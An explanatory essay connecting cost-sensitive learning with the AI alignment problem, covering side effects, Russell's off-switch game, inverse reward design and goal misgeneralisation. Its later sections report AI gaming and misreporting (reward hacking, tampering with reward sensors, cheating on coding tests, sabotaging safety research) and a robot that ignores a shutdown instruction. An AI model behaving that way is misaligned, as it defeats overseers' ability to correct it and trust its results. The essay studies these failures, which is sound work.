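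Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, gave an early warning that a machine's programmed goal might not match what people want. The game-playing machines of the time gave numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained and chose the move with the highest total. Wiener expected that people would one day use learning machines to control weapons. These machines would have to learn from war games, and if the rules for winning did not match what the country wanted, a machine might win "on points" and sacrifice national survival. Similarly, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody buys. Wiener thought speed made these failures more dangerous, because people might not understand a fast machine's plan until it was too late to stop it.

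### Costs that nobody writes down

When engineers do not set the cost of a mistake, a default applies. A flat loss, which may have contributed to the Google Photos error, assigns every mistake the same cost, so training does not prioritize avoiding the worst ones. A missing cost can also distort every decision. For example, if a lender's training method assigns no cost to refusing good customers, the resulting model refuses everyone.

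An agent's objective has similar gaps, except that anything left out usually gets a default value of zero. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to carry a box across a room with a vase in its path. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 0.1 for each second it takes.

| Route | Time | Vase | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
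| Straight ahead | 20 seconds | Broken | 8.0 |
| Around the vase | 22 seconds | Intact | 7.8 |

The robot breaks the vase to save two seconds. Its objective implies that the vase is worth less than those two seconds, though nobody decided that. A penalty of more than 0.2 points would protect this vase, but the robot could also damage the walls or short out an electrical socket, and engineers cannot foresee every such accident. Amodei and colleagues call these harms negative side effects. They argue that an objective about one aspect of the world may "implicitly express indifference" to the rest, so an agent may cause major damage for a tiny advantage. Even when engineers do penalize a harm, the penalty can be too small, as in the self-driving rewards with very small crash penalties.

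### Russell's uncertain machine

Stuart Russell proposes that a machine should never treat its stated objective as final. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) quotes his view that what people ask for is evidence of what they want, but "not ground truth". Russell's three principles in *Human Compatible* are that the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, that it starts out uncertain what they are, and that it learns about them from human behaviour.

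The same idea can apply to a cost matrix. Suppose the screening clinic's software assigns equal probability to two cost ratios, 9:1 and 99:1, and a patient has a 5% risk.

| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Clear the patient | 2.70 |
| Flag the patient | 0.95 |
| Ask a doctor which ratio is right, then decide | 0.70 |

Asking is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.25 units. It would be pointless for a patient with a 30% risk, because the clinic should flag that patient at either ratio. Software that couldn't ask would use the average ratio of 54:1 and behave just like software with that ratio in an ordinary cost matrix.

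Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley studied a version of this choice called the off-switch game. In an example from Quanta Magazine, a robot must decide whether to book an expensive hotel room for a woman named Harriet. It estimates that the booking's value to her is between −40 and +60, with an average of +10. If every value in that range is equally likely, checking with Harriet first is worth 18 on average, compared with 10 for booking without asking, because she will stop the booking if she would dislike it. A robot that is uncertain about her preferences therefore has a reason to let her switch it off.

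This assumes that Harriet knows what she wants. If she gave the wrong answer at random more than about 31% of the time, the robot would do better to book without asking. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed *Human Compatible*, describes two further objections. One comes from Ryan Carey, who showed that a robot with mistaken beliefs about people's preferences may ignore an instruction to shut down. The clinic's software would have a similar fault if it considered only ratios of 5:1 and 9:1. It would clear the patient with a 5% risk without asking, even if the true ratio were 99:1.

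Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that a robot will stop deferring to people once it has learned all it can about their preferences. Shah thinks this is a problem only if the robot has learned the wrong preferences. Russell answers that a machine should never rule out any possible preference, but Shah doubts that this is computationally feasible.

### Reading an objective as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, developed a way for a robot to infer what its designer meant from the objective the designer wrote. They assume that designers choose objectives that work well in the situations they have in mind. If w is the intended objective and w̃ the written one, then

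P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × reward under w when a robot follows w̃ in the training environment),

where β is higher for a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule converts this into a probability for each objective the designer might have intended.

Suppose a designer named Alice gives each square of dirt a cost of 1 and each square of grass a cost of 3. Her training map has two routes, one with six squares of dirt and one with three squares of grass, so her costs send the robot along the dirt. She never thought about lava, and the software gives it a cost of 0. Suppose also that β is 1 and that Alice's only alternative was an objective that sent the robot over the grass. The table lists four sets of costs she might have intended, all equally likely at first.

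| Intended cost of dirt, grass and lava | Probability, given what Alice wrote | Cost of a shortcut with two squares of dirt and one of lava |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 0 | 32.8% | 2 |
| 1, 3, 100 | 32.8% | 102 |
| 1, 3, −100 | 32.8% | −98 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1.6% | 2 |

The last row is unlikely because if Alice did not mind grass, she would have wanted the shorter route. But the training map contained no lava, so her costs provide no evidence about whether lava is harmless, disastrous or wonderful.

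Suppose the robot can take either the shortcut or a detour over six squares of dirt, which costs 6 in every row. The shortcut costs 2 on average, so a robot that minimised expected cost would still drive into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead make the robot compare the worst cases, 102 for the shortcut and 6 for the detour, so it takes the detour.

Because the robot is cautious, its choice of route can depend on the baseline. With expected costs, as in Elkan's cost matrices, adding the same amount to every option doesn't change which one is best. But if we add 100 to both routes in the third row, the detour's worst case becomes 106, and the cautious robot takes the shortcut through the lava. The team tried several baselines, and one based on what the robot encountered in training worked best.

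In simulations, robots that used this method entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. The method helped even when the robots had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target, and the others because the sorting made it harder to infer which objectives the designer might have intended.

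A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask their designers about such cases. Their method must also solve a planning problem repeatedly, and it works only if one of the objectives the robot considers is close to the intended one. They tested it on simple grid maps and did not study how real designers make mistakes.

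### Did AI safety researchers build on cost-sensitive learning?

The published record suggests that people writing about how to specify what an AI should do mostly did not draw on cost-sensitive learning or on Wald's theory of decisions. Wiener discusses the game theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, but not Wald's work. None of the 170 works cited by Amodei and colleagues is about cost-sensitive learning, and Elkan appears among them only as a co-author of a survey on privacy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw on earlier work about designing rewards, on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of how listeners infer what a speaker means, and on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Russell's proposal also grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which he had worked on since 1998. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) compares the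 specification problem to incomplete contracts in economics, which cannot state what should happen in every situation.

Reference lists don't show everything researchers know, and Russell clearly saw a connection. According to Shah, *Human Compatible* treats expected loss in statistics, cost functions in engineering and reward in reinforcement learning as examples of a fixed objective that a machine optimises. The book also uses a photo classifier's loss function to explain what can go wrong. The two fields therefore share the older idea that a good decision is one with the lowest expected cost, but they seem to have developed it largely separately.

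Cost-sensitive learning anticipated part of the specification problem, but people have mostly drawn the link in hindsight. Autor and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they were trying to "bridge" cost-sensitive learning and AI alignment, and they cite both Elkan and Wiener. They would have had little need to connect the two fields if alignment researchers had been building on Elkan's work all along.

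### An agent's outcomes cannot be listed

A classifier with 1,000 labels can make 999,000 different mistakes. Engineers can't set a penalty for each one by hand, but they can list the mistakes, group them and look for the worst. A robot that can move in four directions has about 1.1 trillion possible sequences of 20 moves, and each may affect things its designers never considered. Engineers therefore have to score an agent with a formula based on a few features of the world, and anything the formula leaves out has no effect on the score.

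Even a familiar task is hard to describe completely. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that when asked what they want from a driverless car, people would say collision avoidance. But very cautious cars brake so often that passengers feel sick, and Sadigh has been stuck behind cars that stopped for something like a plastic bag.

One way to cover harms that nobody listed is to penalise an agent for changing its surroundings, but Amodei and colleagues found problems with several versions of this penalty. A robot that loses points for any change from the starting state will also try to stop other people from changing things. Engineers could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is not always safe, for instance if the robot is carrying a heavy box. They could also limit how much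 influence the agent has, but one standard measure of influence counts a button that cuts power to a million homes as only one bit of information.

Developers of language models learn an objective from people's ratings of answers instead of writing a complete one. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes the result as a partial encoding of human values. It uses three theoretical models to determine when such an encoding is accurate enough, and when an agent with catastrophic values could still pass the check. With a cost matrix, by contrast, engineers can calculate how wrong a cost would have to be to change a decision.

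### Agents can interfere with their scores

During training, a classifier's predictions usually have no effect on the labels it must match. If it classifies an ill patient as healthy, the label is still "ill". But an agent's actions can change the evidence that determines its score. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess. It could earn the full reward by closing its eyes. If it were rewarded for each mess it cleaned up, it could make new messes to clean. They call this reward hacking. An agent with enough access might also change the sensor or program that calculates its reward.

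Some prediction systems fall between these two cases. Amodei and colleagues describe an algorithm that displays popular advertisements in larger type, which attracts more clicks. An advertisement that was briefly popular can therefore dominate permanently, and clicks stop being good evidence of which advertisements are useful. Social media feeds can have the same problem. Engineers can correct the weights in such a formula, but they also need to know how the system's choices affect the data.

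### A correct loss can produce the wrong aim

An agent may learn the wrong goal even if its reward is right. In experiments published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. Getting the coin and running to the right had earned the same reward in training.

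Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind found another example in the same year. Their agent learned to visit coloured spheres in a particular order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner even though it kept receiving penalties. Classifiers can also learn a misleading pattern and then give wrong answers, but these agents skilfully pursued the wrong goal.

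In 2025, Ariana Azarbal, Alex Turner and colleagues found a related effect in a language model. They prompted the model to cheat on programming tasks, discarded every solution that cheated, and trained it on the rest. Even so, the model then cheated more often than before. They suspected that the honest solutions still contained traces of reasoning about how to cheat.

Later that year, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests also misbehaved in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. The reward was the same in both cases, so it could not alone have determined what the model learned.

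Turner objects more broadly to treating a reward as a specification of a system's goal. In many training methods, a reward makes whatever led to the rewarded action more likely to happen again, and its size determines how strongly the experience changes the network. The network need not represent the reward or try to obtain it. Similarly, a class weight of 99 makes each ill patient's record change a classifier 99 times as much, but the classifier isn't trying to obtain weight. On this view, training strengthened the CoinRun agents' habit of running to the right because that habit led to reward, not because the agents misunderstood their objective.

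This objection applies less to systems that search for the plan with the highest score, as the robots in the lava simulations did. Training could also produce a system that does try to maximise its reward, particularly if it can work out how people will grade it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* cites work from 2025 in which an agent hacked its reward even when an aligned model supervised it.

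Turner's argument still implies that engineers can learn only a limited amount from inspecting an objective. Autor and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in classifiers, where weights set to the right costs could weaken what a network learned. Engineers can compare classifiers by the total cost of their decisions on new cases, but for agents they also need tests in which the intended goal and the likely alternatives lead to different actions. Langosco's team could detect the problem in CoinRun only by moving the coin. Training on some levels with the coin in other places made the agents much more likely to go after it.
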